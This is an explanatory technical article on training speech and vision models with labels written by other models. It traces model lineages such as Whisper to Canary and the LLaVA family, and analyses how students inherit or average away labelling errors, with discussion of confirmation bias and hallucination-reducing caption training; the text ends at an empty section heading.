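# Training perception models on labels written by other models, and how errors are inherited

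## What model-written labels are and how to trace where they came from

A perception model takes images, video or sound as input and recognises, describes or transcribes what is there. Examples include speech recognisers, image captioners and chatbots that answer questions about photographs. Developers train these models on examples that pair an input with a piece of text, called a label. For a long time people wrote most of the labels, but now other models write a large share of them. For example, a speech recogniser transcribes hundreds of thousands of hours of audio, or a captioner describes millions of pictures, and a new model learns from the output.

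Training on model-written labels is cheap, and some of the most accurate open speech recognisers depend on it. It can also pass mistakes from one model to the next. If an older model regularly transcribes applause as "thank you", a newer model trained on its transcripts may do the same. An inherited error is one that the newer model makes because the older one made it. Finding these errors requires knowing which models wrote, filtered or scored the data, and which parts of older models the new one reuses. A model's lineage is the record of this information.

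### Captions, transcripts and pseudo-labels

A caption describes an image, a video clip or a sound, for example "two men carry a piano down a staircase". A transcript gives the words spoken in a recording. Chatbots that take images also learn from questions paired with answers, such as how many people a photograph shows. Models write all these types of label. They also add punctuation to transcripts, mark when sentences start, translate text and judge which of two answers is better.

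A label is a pseudo-label when a model wrote it and training treats it as the truth. Gandhi, von Platen and Rush (2023), in *Distil-Whisper*, define the term by a substitution. A speech recogniser ordinarily learns by minimising

−Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, audio)

where the y's are the words, or fragments of words, in the reference transcript, and P is the probability that the model gives to each one, given the audio and the words before it. To train on pseudo-labels, the developer keeps the formula and puts another model's transcript in place of y. A wrong word in that transcript then counts exactly as much as a right one.

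Cost is the usual reason for using model-written labels. Human transcripts of speech are scarce because they take so much paid work, as Koluguri, Sekoyan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Granary*, and they are even scarcer for smaller languages. The collection they built with model-written transcripts, also called Granary, holds 643,237 hours of speech in 25 European languages. One person listening for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 320 years to hear it all once, and transcribing it would take even longer.

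The web has billions of pictures with text beside them, but much of that text is a file name, a headline or a product code, and it describes the picture badly or not at all. The developers of LLaVA, a line of open chatbots that take images, had one of their own models write new captions. They trained on those captions in place of low-quality web data, as they describe in a blog post on training choices (LLaVA, 2024).

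Developers sometimes replace a dataset's existing transcripts with model-written ones. Gandhi and colleagues pooled nine public speech datasets and had a model transcribe all the audio again, partly to make the format consistent. They kept the original transcripts to check the new ones against.

### Labeller, student and judge

Suppose a team wants a small model that describes photographs on a phone. It has a million photographs and no captions. A large captioning model, the labeller (many papers call it the teacher), writes a caption for each one. A filter, which may be a simple rule or another model, throws out captions that look wrong. The small model, the student, trains on the remaining captions and their photographs. The team then runs the student on a thousand new photographs, and a further model, the judge, scores each description.

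Speech teams can often score a labeller's transcript against a human reference instead of using a judge. The reference is a transcript that people wrote or checked without seeing the labeller's version. The score is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. A photograph has no single correct description, so counting word errors works badly for image descriptions, and judges have become common there.

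Labeller, student and judge are roles, and one model can fill two of them. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines the three roles formally for text-only models and finds that a judge tends to overrate a student when the judge and the labeller are related. A family tree shows these relationships. It starts from the student and works backwards, recording for each model the source of its labels, the model whose weights it started from, and any other models that altered or filtered the data.

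### From Whisper to Canary and Parakeet

Whisper is a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022 and has revised since. Zolkepli (2026) reports in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* that users download the large-v3 version about 4.6 million times a month, eight times as often as its nearest open rival. Zolkepli also lists the models and datasets derived from it.

OpenAI trained the first Whisper on 680,000 hours of web audio and the text that accompanied it, which was of uneven quality. According to the description of *Whisper large-v3*, OpenAI trained that model on 1 million hours of weakly labelled audio and 4 million hours that the previous version, large-v2, had transcribed. Anyone who labels data with large-v3 is therefore also indirectly passing on some of what large-v2 wrote.

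Gandhi and colleagues made Distil-Whisper, a smaller and faster speech recogniser, from Whisper. They used Whisper large-v2 to transcribe 21,170 hours of speech, and a filter dropped every clip on which its transcript strayed too far from the dataset's own. Training pushed Distil-Whisper to match both the words Whisper chose and the probabilities it gave to every possible next word. Distil-Whisper also copies parts of Whisper's network, which has an encoder that turns sound into lists of numbers and a decoder that turns those numbers into words. In the larger of the two released models, the decoder began as a copy of the first and last of large-v2's 32 decoder layers. The encoder is a copy of Whisper's, and the developers froze it during training, so if Whisper's encoder loses a distinction between two sounds, Distil-Whisper's does too, and better labels cannot restore it.

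Kotoba Technologies' *Kotoba-Whisper (v2.0)* applies the same recipe to Japanese. The teacher is large-v3, and the student keeps its whole encoder. The training set is 7.2 million clips of Japanese television, about five seconds each, after a filter removed transcripts with a word error rate above 10. Kotoba-Whisper is one generation further from the original web text than Distil-Whisper, because large-v3 was itself trained on labels from large-v2.

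The chip company NVIDIA built a branch that uses Whisper's words without its weights. Koluguri and colleagues started from about 1.06 million hours of audio in three public collections. Two of these came with YouTube captions; in the third, MOSEL, the transcripts were already the work of Whisper large-v3. The team ran large-v3 over the audio afresh, and several other models contributed:

- Parakeet, NVIDIA's own recogniser, in an early version with 110 million parameters, supplied timestamps for a set of English audiobooks.
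- Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model, restored punctuation and capital letters.
- EuroLLM-9B translated transcripts into English, and a quality-estimation model, cometoid-wmt23, helped to filter the translations.

About 61% of the hours survived the filters and became Granary.

Sekoyan, Koluguri and colleagues (2025), in *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3*, then trained the two models named in the title, starting from checkpoints (saved states) of NVIDIA's earlier models. Canary, which transcribes and translates, was trained on 1.7 million hours of audio, including Granary, a further batch of machine translations, and 227,000 hours with human labels. Parakeet was trained on the roughly 660,000 of those hours that are for transcription only. Whisper often hallucinates on audio without speech, writing sentences that are not in the recording. The developers therefore added 36,000 hours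 of non-speech audio paired with empty transcripts. One reason they give is that the new models might inherit hallucinations from Whisper's labels.

"Trained on Granary" is a fair summary, but it leaves out two overlaps. An early version of Parakeet helped split the data into segments that a later version learned from. For translation, one model, wmt22-comet-da, both filtered the training data and graded the result. In the last stage of Canary's training, Sekoyan and colleagues kept only translations that this model scored above 0.85, then used it again to evaluate the finished student. During that stage, the score for translation into English rose from 73.2 to 79.3. Much of the gain may well be real, since the stage also rebalanced languages and subject matter, but the score alone can't distinguish better translations from ones that are just closer to what wmt22-comet-da scores highly.

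### From LLaVA-1.5 to LLaVA-OneVision

The ties are more complicated in *LLaVA-1.5*. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built the model from an image encoder called CLIP, a language model called Vicuna, and a small connector network that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. They trained the connector on 558,000 captioned images, then tuned the system on 665,000 examples of questions, instructions and answers.

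Models wrote much of this text. BLIP, an older captioning model, wrote the captions for the 558,000 images, according to a copy of a later LLaVA model's data sheet in Codesota's *LLaVA*. The same sheet lists 158,000 instruction examples from GPT. Liu and colleagues explain that the LLaVA project made its instruction data by giving a text-only GPT-4 human captions and object positions from COCO, a standard image dataset, which it expanded into conversations, detailed descriptions and reasoning questions. Because GPT-4 did not receive the images, any visual detail in its answers that was missing from the human annotations is a guess. Vicuna had also learned from OpenAI's models, and Li and colleagues class it as a student of GPT-4.

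LLaVA-NeXT, also called LLaVA-1.6, followed in January 2024. According to the release notes (LLaVA, 2024), it reuses the pretrained connector of LLaVA-1.5. The instruction data grew to 760,000 examples. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, wrote some of the new answers, including 15,000 to requests that users had typed into LLaVA's public demo. The developers also revised LLaVA-1.5's data by dropping one captioning set and adding sets on documents and charts.

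The 34B model's connector cannot be a straight copy of LLaVA-1.5's. LLaVA-1.5 came only in 7B and 13B sizes, and the release notes list a connector of 21 million parameters for the 7B model, 31.5 million for the 13B and 58.7 million for the 34B. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLaVA-OneVision builds on a large set of detailed image descriptions written by the 34B model, LLaVA-NeXT-34B. On this route, LLaVA-1.5's influence passes through training data and not through the copied connector.

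A copy of the project's software notes on Ecosyste.ms lists the recaptioned collections. One has 558,000 images, the same number as the set that BLIP captioned. If it is the same set, LLaVA-NeXT-34B wrote new labels for images that had been paired with BLIP's labels in its own training data.

*LLaVA-OneVision-2* (2026) starts from a checkpoint of LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 and reuses that model's two main datasets unchanged (about 85 million image-text pairs and 22 million instruction examples). It refers readers to the earlier release for the sources of those datasets, so anyone tracing a single caption has to consult at least one earlier document.

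### Degrees of relatedness

The ties in the two trees differ considerably in strength. The table names them in order, roughly from closest to most distant, starting with the same model in two jobs and ending with a common source of recordings or pictures. Two models can have several ties at once. For example, Distil-Whisper learned from Whisper's output and also contains its encoder.

| Degree | Meaning | Example |
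|---|---|---|
| Same model | One version of one model does two jobs | wmt22-comet-da, which filtered Canary's translation data and scored its translations |
| Trained on its output | One model learned from labels that the other wrote, directly or through a model in between | Whisper large-v3 and Canary-1B-v2 |
| Same series | Close versions of one product, or a trimmed copy | Whisper large-v3 and large-v3-turbo |
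| Same family | One developer's line of models, with similar designs and much training data in common | GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo |
| Shared component | Both contain the same encoder, connector or language model | Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Molmo-7B-D, from different developers, both with a Qwen language model |
| Shared source data | Both learned from the same recordings, images or human annotations | Distil-Whisper and Canary-1B-v2, which both use recordings of the European Parliament |

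Models in the same series can be very closely related. OpenAI made *Whisper large-v3-turbo* by removing 28 of large-v3's 32 decoder layers and training the result further. Using one to check the other's transcripts would give little independent evidence that those transcripts are correct.

Li and colleagues measured how much the degree of relatedness matters, again for text-only models. GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-flash each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained one copy of a small model, Mistral-7B, on each set of answers, then had judges choose between the two students. If a student wins 60% of comparisons under a related judge and 40% under an unrelated one, the average is 50%, and the related judge's figure is 20% above it. The study's score is the mean of this excess over the two students.

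The bias score was 23.6% when the same model was both labeller and judge. When the labeller was instead a model trained on the judge's output, the score was 19.3% or 22.3%, depending on the prompts. It fell to 8.9% for judges from the labeller's series, such as GPT-4-turbo for GPT-4o, and to 2.8% for older members of the family, such as GPT-3.5-turbo. The older judges are also weaker, so how distantly the judge is related to the labeller may not explain all of the drop to 2.8%. Using the same model as labeller and judge doesn't always produce a bias. The score was about zero for the pair GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3, with each judging its own Mistral student.

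Nobody has separated the degrees this cleanly for perception models. Koyama and colleagues find that LLaVA-1.5 favours its successors' captions when used as a judge, and they suggest the reused connector and overlapping training data as likely causes. Both are present together in the LLaVA family, so the result doesn't show how much each contributes.

### What to record, and what stays unknown

Tracing a particular mistake to its origin requires a record for each label, because a family tree of models is too coarse. Koluguri and colleagues describe their process in enough detail to fill in such a record for a typical clip, here a Croatian speech in the European Parliament.

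| What to record | Entry for the clip |
|---|---|
| Input and its source | Parliament recording from the VoxPopuli collection |
| Earlier label, if any | For about a third of the Croatian audio, a MOSEL transcript, also by Whisper large-v3 |
| Labeller, exact version and software | Whisper large-v3, run with FasterWhisper |
| Prompt and settings | Language predicted in a first pass and supplied in the second; five candidate transcripts kept in play at each step |
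| Preparation of the input | A speech detector, Silero, marked where speech occurs |
| Edits by other models | Punctuation and capitals by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, unless its text differed from Whisper's by more than 5% of characters |
| Filters and thresholds | Repeated phrases, overlong words, known hallucinations, odd speaking rates, invalid characters, language confidence below 0.8 |
| Labels made from this one | English translation by EuroLLM-9B |

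The line on edits shows why a general description of the process is not enough to trace an error. Qwen could change a few letters as well as the punctuation, and if it changed too many, the pipeline reverted to Whisper's text. A reader who finds a misspelt name cannot tell which model misspelt it without a note on the individual clip.

The record should include the prompt, because changing the prompt can change the label for the same input. An early stage of LLaVA-1.5 answered in a full sentence when asked the colour of a man's shirt, but answered "Yellow" when Liu and colleagues added a request for a single word or phrase. A student model trained on full sentences will learn to answer differently from one trained on single words or phrases.

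Few datasets publish this much detail. RLAIF-V, a dataset in which models compare answers about images, publishes some of it. In the copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, each row lists the model that answered and the model that gave feedback. One row pairs an answer by LLaVA-1.5-7B with feedback from LLaVA-NeXT-34B, which shows that both models come from the same family.

Other branches stop at a model whose developer does not publish its training data. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) notes that this is true of the best-performing models of its kind. A team that buys captions from such a model can record its name, the dated version, the prompt and the filter, but cannot find out whether it was trained on another model's captions or on the images that the team is saving for its tests. Two models with no recorded link in a family tree may therefore still be linked. Koyama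 and colleagues found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different companies, favoured each other's captions, but they could not determine whether common training data or similar design was the cause.

A company can release a model's weights and keep its training data private, so downloadable weights are not enough to trace where its labels came from. Li and colleagues used the raw pretrained versions of Mistral and Qwen as students because the versions tuned for conversation might already have learned from another model's answers. Labels described as human can also be doubtful. In one of the YouTube collections used to build Granary, there is no guarantee that a person checked even the captions that uploaders entered by hand.

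A model's output sometimes hints that it was trained on another model's labels, even when this was not disclosed. Li and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell which of three student models had written an answer, and it was right 82.4% of the time, compared with a third by chance. However, the classifier had learned from examples of all three students' answers, which an outsider examining an unknown model would not have. Fixed phrases are another clue. Whisper so often inserts "Sous-titrage Société Radio-Canada", a Canadian broadcaster's subtitling credit, into French transcripts that Koluguri and colleagues filter for that exact phrase. If a new recogniser writes the same credit over silence, it may have learned from Whisper's transcripts, but it may equally have learned from the broadcaster's own subtitles.

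## Which labelling errors a student learns and which it averages away

With enough training data, a student tends to average away the random errors in its labels and learn the systematic ones. A random error is unrelated to anything in the input, as when a captioner occasionally mentions a handbag that isn't there, whatever the photograph shows. A systematic error recurs when the input contains a particular feature. *Symbal* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes reports on chest X-rays and wrongly diagnoses an enlarged heart when the picture shows a pacemaker. Which mistakes a student repeats therefore depends largely on whether they follow a pattern it can learn, and a family tree showing that it learned from Whisper or LLaVA doesn't include that information.

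### The labeller's probabilities as the target

The training formula in the previous section, which sums −log P over the words of the label, is called cross-entropy. Suppose x is a kind of input, such as street photographs with a bus, and q(y | x) is the share of those inputs on which the labeller writes the label y. If the student gives each label the probability p(y | x), its average loss on inputs of this kind is

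−Σ_y q(y | x) log p(y | x)

This sum equals the entropy of q, which is fixed, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to p, which measures how far p is from q and is zero only when the two are the same. The loss is therefore lowest when the student's probabilities match the labeller's. If the labeller mentions a handbag on 12% of such photographs, a student scores best by giving "handbag" a probability of 12%, regardless of how many of the photographs actually contain one.

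A student that matches the labeller's probabilities can still give right answers, because it may output only the most probable label. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, work out when that label is correct. The probability that the labeller writes label k is

q(k | x) = Σᵢ P(true label is i | x) × P(labeller writes k | true label is i, x)

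When the true label is clear, the right label's share is 1 − ε, where ε is the labeller's error rate on inputs of that kind. The right label is the most probable as long as its share is larger than that of any single wrong label. If there are c possible labels and the errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones, each wrong label's share is ε/(c − 1), so the condition is ε < (c − 1)/c. The student can therefore tolerate an error rate of up to 90% with ten labels and 99.9% with a thousand. If all the errors go to the same wrong label, the limit is 50%.

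The condition must hold separately for each kind of input, so a low average error rate is not enough. Captions and transcripts often have more than one correct wording, so the most probable wording can be wrong even when most of the labels are right. For example, a labeller might call a certain type of rucksack a "handbag" 40% of the time, a "backpack" 30% and a "rucksack" 30%.

### The handbag example

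In a hypothetical example, a large set of images contains no handbags, and 20% of the images show a bus. Two labellers each wrongly label 12% of the images "handbag". Labeller A makes this error at random, while labeller B makes it on 60% of the bus images and on no others.

| | Labeller A | Labeller B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels on bus images | 12% | 60% |
| Wrong labels on other images | 12% | 0% |
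| Wrong labels overall | 12% | 12% |
| Errors of a student that outputs the most probable label | 0% | 20% (every bus image) |
| Errors of a student that samples its output | About 12%, on all kinds of image | About 12%, all on bus images |

Trained on A's labels, the student gives "handbag" a probability of 12% on every image, so its most probable answer is always that there is no handbag. Trained on B's labels, it gives "handbag" a probability of 60% on bus images. Because this is above one half, it makes the mistake on all of them and is wrong on 20% of the set, which is worse than its labeller. If B had made the mistake on 40% of the bus images, the student would never have made it, because it always chooses the most probable label and "handbag" would have been below one half.

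A student that chooses each answer at random, in proportion to its probability, neither removes A's errors nor amplifies B's. Both labellers are wrong 12% of the time, so counting wrong labels in a random sample can't distinguish them. Someone has to look at what the mislabelled images have in common.

### Too little data, or a student that cannot see the pattern

The zero and the 20% in the table are for a student that has plenty of data and can recognise a bus. If a student with less data goes by the majority of the labels it has seen for each kind of image, it copies A's error 12% of the time after a single example. With three examples the majority is wrong about 4% of the time, and with five about 1.4%. For bus images labelled by B, more data makes the student less accurate. It is wrong 60% of the time after one example, 65% after three and 98% after 101.

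If the student cannot distinguish bus images from other images, it cannot distinguish B's errors from A's either, and it does not learn them. If it can recognise large vehicles but cannot tell buses from lorries, it may extend the error to lorries. Suppose 90% of images of large vehicles show a bus and the rest show a lorry. B then labels 54% of large vehicles "handbag", and the student applies that label to lorries too, even though B always labelled them correctly.

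Whether an error behaves like random noise thus depends on both the student and the labeller. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, point out that when a model writes the labels, no outside process corrupts them. A labeller that always outputs its most probable answer gives the same image the same label every time, so each of its mistakes has a cause in the image. These mistakes average away only if the cause is too intricate for the student to learn or too rare in its training data.

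### Experiments with random and patterned errors

Students can withstand a large amount of random error. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled examples to a standard set of handwritten digits for every correctly labelled one. About 11 labels in every 101 were then right, against about 10 for each wrong digit, yet a small network trained on them still classified 91% of new digits correctly. The network needed more correct labels as the noise increased. It needed 2,000 to reach 90% accuracy when each came with 10 random ones, and 10,000 when each came with 50.

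Rolnick and colleagues also skewed the errors towards particular wrong digits, and accuracy held up until a wrong digit was nearly as common as the right one. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) proves robustness to errors spread evenly over the wrong labels. The proof also covers very large networks if their estimates converge on the right probabilities as the amount of data grows.

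In all of that work, the errors depended at most on the image's class. Oyen and colleagues tested errors that depend on the individual input, using artificial data with up to ten classes. The most harmful pattern gave the clearest examples of each class, those furthest from any class boundary, their most likely wrong label. It reduced accuracy significantly with only 10% or 20% of the labels wrong.

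In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) compared a labeller's own errors with random errors at equal accuracy. They trained simple labellers on some of the internal features that a language model computes for science questions. Each student could use all of its labeller's features and more, so it could reproduce the labeller's mistakes exactly. The students were not much more accurate than their labellers, and they agreed with them more often than the labellers were right. When the researchers instead used correct labels and flipped enough at random to match the labellers' accuracy, the students became much more accurate than their labels. In a third version, the researchers added random flips to the output of a labeller that used 300 features. The student ended up about as accurate as that labeller had been before the flips, which suggests that it averaged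 away the flips and learned the labeller's own errors.

Medical images show the same contrast. In *Label noise in segmentation networks*, Vorontsov and Kadoury (2021) added errors to the outlines of brain tumours on MRI scans. The networks handled unbiased errors well or fairly well but were sensitive to errors biased in one direction, such as outlines that were always too large. Stopping training early is a common defence against noisy labels, because networks often learn the main pattern before the exceptions. According to *Learning to Segment from Noisy Annotations* (2023), early stopping does not eliminate biased errors, because a network fits them quickly and becomes overconfident in them.

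*Pseudo2Real* (Lin, Li Liang and colleagues, 2025) trained Whisper Tiny, the smallest Whisper speech recognition model, on English spoken with ten African accents. Its average word error rate was 89.3% after training on pseudo-labels and 62.6% after training on human transcripts of the same accents. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to errors that recur with an accent, but the difference alone doesn't show how much came from these errors rather than random mistakes. Keeping only the transcripts in which the labeller was confident lowered the rate only to 88.7%, as one would expect if the labeller was confident in many of its mistakes.

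### How a student can beat its labeller

Averaging is the simplest way for a student to become more accurate than its labeller, as the student of labeller A does. It can also benefit from its own limits. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show this exactly for linear students, such as a simple classifier trained on top of a frozen image encoder. They split the labeller's error into a part that the student can represent, e₁, and a part that it cannot, e₂. In the basic case,

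labeller's squared error = |e₁|² + |e₂|²

student's squared error = A + |e₁|²

where A is the error that the student would have even with perfect labels. The student inherits e₁ in full and filters out e₂, so it beats the labeller whenever |e₂|² is larger than A. In one of their examples the labellers have an average squared error of 5 in two different settings, and the student's error is 3 in one setting and 6 in the other. Choosing the most accurate labeller is therefore not always the best choice for a given student. In a simulation with structured errors, the rank correlation between a labeller's accuracy and its value to the student was only 0.34, compared with 0.70 when the errors had no structure. Li and Cai's experiments are all synthetic, and a large network that retrains all its layers may behave differently.

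Nobody can calculate e₁ and e₂ from the labels alone. Comparing several labellers reveals where they differ, but it can't reveal a mistake they all make. Li and Cai show that a limited number of correct labels can provide the missing information.

In an example from Lang and colleagues, a crude rule labels film reviews as positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", and negative if it appears less often. A student that counts words can learn this rule perfectly, mistakes included, and so be no more accurate than the rule. The researchers instead used a student that received a numerical summary of each review's meaning and could not reproduce the rule exactly. The rule mislabelled 11% of the negative reviews it covered, while the student mislabelled only 4% of them. The student did no better than the rule on positive reviews, with an error rate of 35% against the rule's 33%.

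Prior knowledge can help because a student that can already tell objects apart learns the correct categories more easily than the labeller's mistakes. Burns and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. The labeller was AlexNet, an old network that is right 56.6% of the time. The students were simple classifiers on top of two DINO networks, which had learned from images without labels.

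| Student | Accuracy with AlexNet's labels | Accuracy with true labels |
|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 63.7% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 64.2% | 74.9% |

Both students beat AlexNet, but AlexNet's mistakes lowered the stronger student's accuracy by more than ten percentage points. In text tasks, Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of the labeller's errors than smaller ones. When they made copying trivial by adding a sentence to every question that gave the labeller's answer, students recovered on average 0.2% of the gap between the labeller and a student trained on true labels, compared with around 20% without the sentence.

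This matters for the pipelines in the previous section, where the labeller is often the larger model. A student that contains parts of its labeller, as Distil-Whisper does, should learn the labeller's mistakes more easily than an unrelated student would. *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets* (2026) notes that even an inaccurate speech recogniser rarely makes exactly the same mistakes as its labeller, because different models tend to make different errors.

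Agreement between similar inputs can also correct a labeller. Developers often train a student to give the same answer for an image and for slightly altered copies of it, for example after cropping or changing the colours. If most of an image's close neighbours have the right label, a student that treats them alike will tend to get that image right too. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, turn this into a guarantee:

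student's error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × labeller's error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

Here the expansion factor c is how much larger a small group of images becomes when all its neighbours of the same class are added, and μ is the share of images that lie too close to another class. The guarantee requires the labeller to be wrong on less than a third of every class and c to be greater than 3. If c is 9 and μ is negligible, the student makes at most a quarter as many errors as its labeller.

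The handbag example shows how a systematic error can remain despite this correction. The proof assumes that mislabelled images are outnumbered by their correctly labelled neighbours. Suppose bus images are neighbours only of other bus images. With labeller A, mislabelled bus images make up 2.4% of the whole set and correctly labelled ones 17.6%, so the neighbours can correct the mistake. With labeller B, mislabelled bus images make up 12% and correctly labelled ones 8%, so the neighbours reinforce it.

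Lang and colleagues extended the theory to students that agree on most neighbours instead of all of them, and tested it on the film reviews, treating paraphrases as neighbours. Their measure of how well the correct labels connect to the wrong ones was 0.85 for negative reviews, where the student improved on the rule, and 0.50 for positive reviews, where it didn't.

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) tested several pairs of image models on four datasets with misleading features. In *Waterbirds*, for example, each type of bird usually appears against a certain background, and a labeller may learn to rely on the background. When the labeller had learned from skewed data and the images it labelled for the students were skewed to the same degree, the students beat it on average on all four datasets. The gain shrank when those images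 were more balanced. One likely reason is that balancing adds more of the unusual combinations that the labeller gets wrong. In the handbag example, raising the share of bus images from 20% to 50% would raise B's error rate from 12% to 30%. The paper's theory predicts that students gain more when they represent the misleading feature differently from the labeller, which is a reason to prefer a student with a different encoder.

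### Confirmation bias

In some training methods the student labels its own data. It learns from a small number of human labels, predicts labels for the remaining images and then trains on those predictions. The student can fit its own wrong predictions, become more confident in them and resist later correction. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) calls this confirmation bias.

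This follows from the cross-entropy loss. Suppose a model gives "handbag" a probability of 60% on an image without one. If the model's prediction is rounded up to a target of 100%, training pushes the wrong probability higher. If the target stays at 60%, the prediction already matches it, so training doesn't correct the error. Only other examples can correct it, either images with human labels or similar images that the model gets right. A related loop can develop over several generations if each student labels the data for the next.

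Arazo and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, with 4,000 human labels. Plain self-labelling gave an error rate of 11.40%. The rate fell to 7.16% when they trained on blends of two images with their labels blended in the same proportion, which makes the network's predictions less confident. With 500 human labels, blending alone left an error rate of 32.10%. A batch of 100 training images then contained about one human label on average, so they set a minimum number of human labels per batch. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) likewise reports that the bias is worse when human labels are scarce. It reports that most of the harm occurs early in training, when more of the pseudo-labels are wrong, and finds that extra labels help more if they are added early.

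Accuracy that peaks early and then falls is a typical sign of the problem. *CW-BASS v2* (2026) describes this pattern in models that outline objects in photographs, even though the labeller was built on DINOv2, a strong image network. In runs with small batches and permissive rules for accepting labels, accuracy peaked within five passes through the data, then dropped steeply. Those runs stopped early and differed from the main comparison in other ways, so they indicate the direction of the effect but not its size.

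Burns and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall in true accuracy when the labeller was a separate, weaker model, sometimes before the student had gone through the data once. On their text tasks, stopping at the point of highest true accuracy recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, and 10 points more than stopping when the student agreed best with the labeller. A team that monitors training only against the labeller's output can miss the peak, because agreement may keep rising while the student learns the labeller's mistakes.

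## Writing captions for images and video

A developer who replaces web text with model-written captions must decide which captioner to use, how long its captions should be, whether it may read the text that came with each picture, and how much of that text to keep for training. Each decision affects which errors recur in the captions, and therefore which ones the student is likely to learn. Long captions can also teach the student to guess, even when every caption is correct, if they mention details that it cannot make out.

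### Choosing the captioner

Most of a typical caption is correct, but captioners differ in the mistakes they tend to make. *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?* (2024) sorts the false details in captions into four main types: colour, position, quantity and specific features. Some mistakes come from the language model inside the captioner. For example, language models' training text often mentions envelopes together with mailing, and one caption described the envelopes in a picture as "likely for mailing purposes". An error like this can recur whenever envelopes appear, so a student model can learn it.

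Captioning hundreds of millions of pictures with a large commercial model such as GPT-4V is expensive. In *Revisit Large-Scale Image-Caption Data in Pre-training Multimodal Foundation Models*, Lai, Saveris and colleagues at Apple (2025) trained a cheaper captioner with 3 billion parameters on text that originally came from people. They took five short human captions per picture, added any text that OCR software found in the image, and had a language model rewrite the result in several formats. They then trained the captioner further on detailed descriptions by human experts.

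Lai and colleagues also trained copies of a chatbot on captions from different sources. The average benchmark score was 58.7 with the longest captions from their own captioner and 56.5 with captions from LLaVA. The two sets differed in style and length as well as accuracy, so accuracy may explain only part of the gap.

### Training a captioner to hallucinate less

Developers can also take an existing captioner and train it to hallucinate less. At Tencent, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training*, did this and then had the captioner describe 100 million pictures. The resulting dataset is Hunyuan-Recap100M. The captioner's training had five steps:

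1. GPT-4o wrote captions for pictures from public datasets. Its prompt asked for a description, then for an improved version with names from the picture's web title, but only where the picture supported them. People reviewed the captions and kept 43,408.
2. Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model that takes images, trained on those captions.
3. The new captioner wrote eight captions for each of 300,000 pictures. One large model split each caption into visual details and another checked the details against the picture. The team paired the best caption for each picture with the worst and kept 218,000 pairs.
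4. The captioner trained on these pairs to prefer the better caption.
5. When it stopped improving, the team repeated steps 3 and 4 with the improved captioner. It described 200,000 more pictures, which gave 139,000 new pairs.

The team chose the pairs so that better and worse captions were about equally long on average. Long captions tend to contain more errors, so the captioner might otherwise have learned just to write shorter ones.

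The training method in steps 4 and 5 is direct preference optimisation (DPO). For each pair, it minimises

−log σ( β log [P(y⁺) / P₀(y⁺)] − β log [P(y⁻) / P₀(y⁻)] )

where y⁺ is the better caption and y⁻ the worse one. P is the probability that the captioner currently gives to a caption for that picture, and P₀ is the probability from a frozen earlier copy, called the reference. β is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the captioner makes the better caption more likely than it was under the reference, and the worse one less likely.

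The gains level off if the pairs and the reference model stay fixed. Once the captioner strongly prefers the better caption in most pairs, the loss is close to zero and further training changes little. The pairs also contain only mistakes that an earlier version of the captioner made. Zhang and colleagues sample new captions, which contain the mistakes that remain, and replace the reference model at the same time. They call this continuous DPO.

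The share of captions with no false details rose from 48.3% for the original Qwen2-VL-7B to 77.9% for the finished captioner. Zhang and colleagues report that the extra round contributed 3.4 percentage points. GPT-4o scored each caption by listing its details and judging each one. GPT-4o had also written the captions in step 1, so a false detail that it tends both to write and to accept would not count as an error.

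To test the captions as training data, the team trained chatbots from the same components on 20 million pictures each:

| Training text | Average of 15 tasks | Student's captions without a false detail | Recognition in 20 subject areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original web text | 53.1 | 68.4% | 36.3 |
| Captions by the original Qwen2-VL-7B | 58.3 | 65.1% | 40.0 |
| Hunyuan-Recap100M | 59.4 | 73.9% | 43.8 |

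The new captions beat web text by about six points on the 15 tasks, but ordinary captions from the untrained captioner already gave about five of those points. More than half of the remaining one-point lead comes from a single task, which measures the share of captions without a false detail. Reducing hallucination in the captions therefore reduced it in the student, with a small effect on most other abilities.

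The gain in recognition was larger. The student scored 45.3 on landmarks, against 35.6 with the untrained captioner's captions, and 44.1 on plants, against 32.2. The names from web titles may have helped. However, its score on celebrities fell from 34.5 to 27.1. GPT-4o was again the judge.

### Short and long captions

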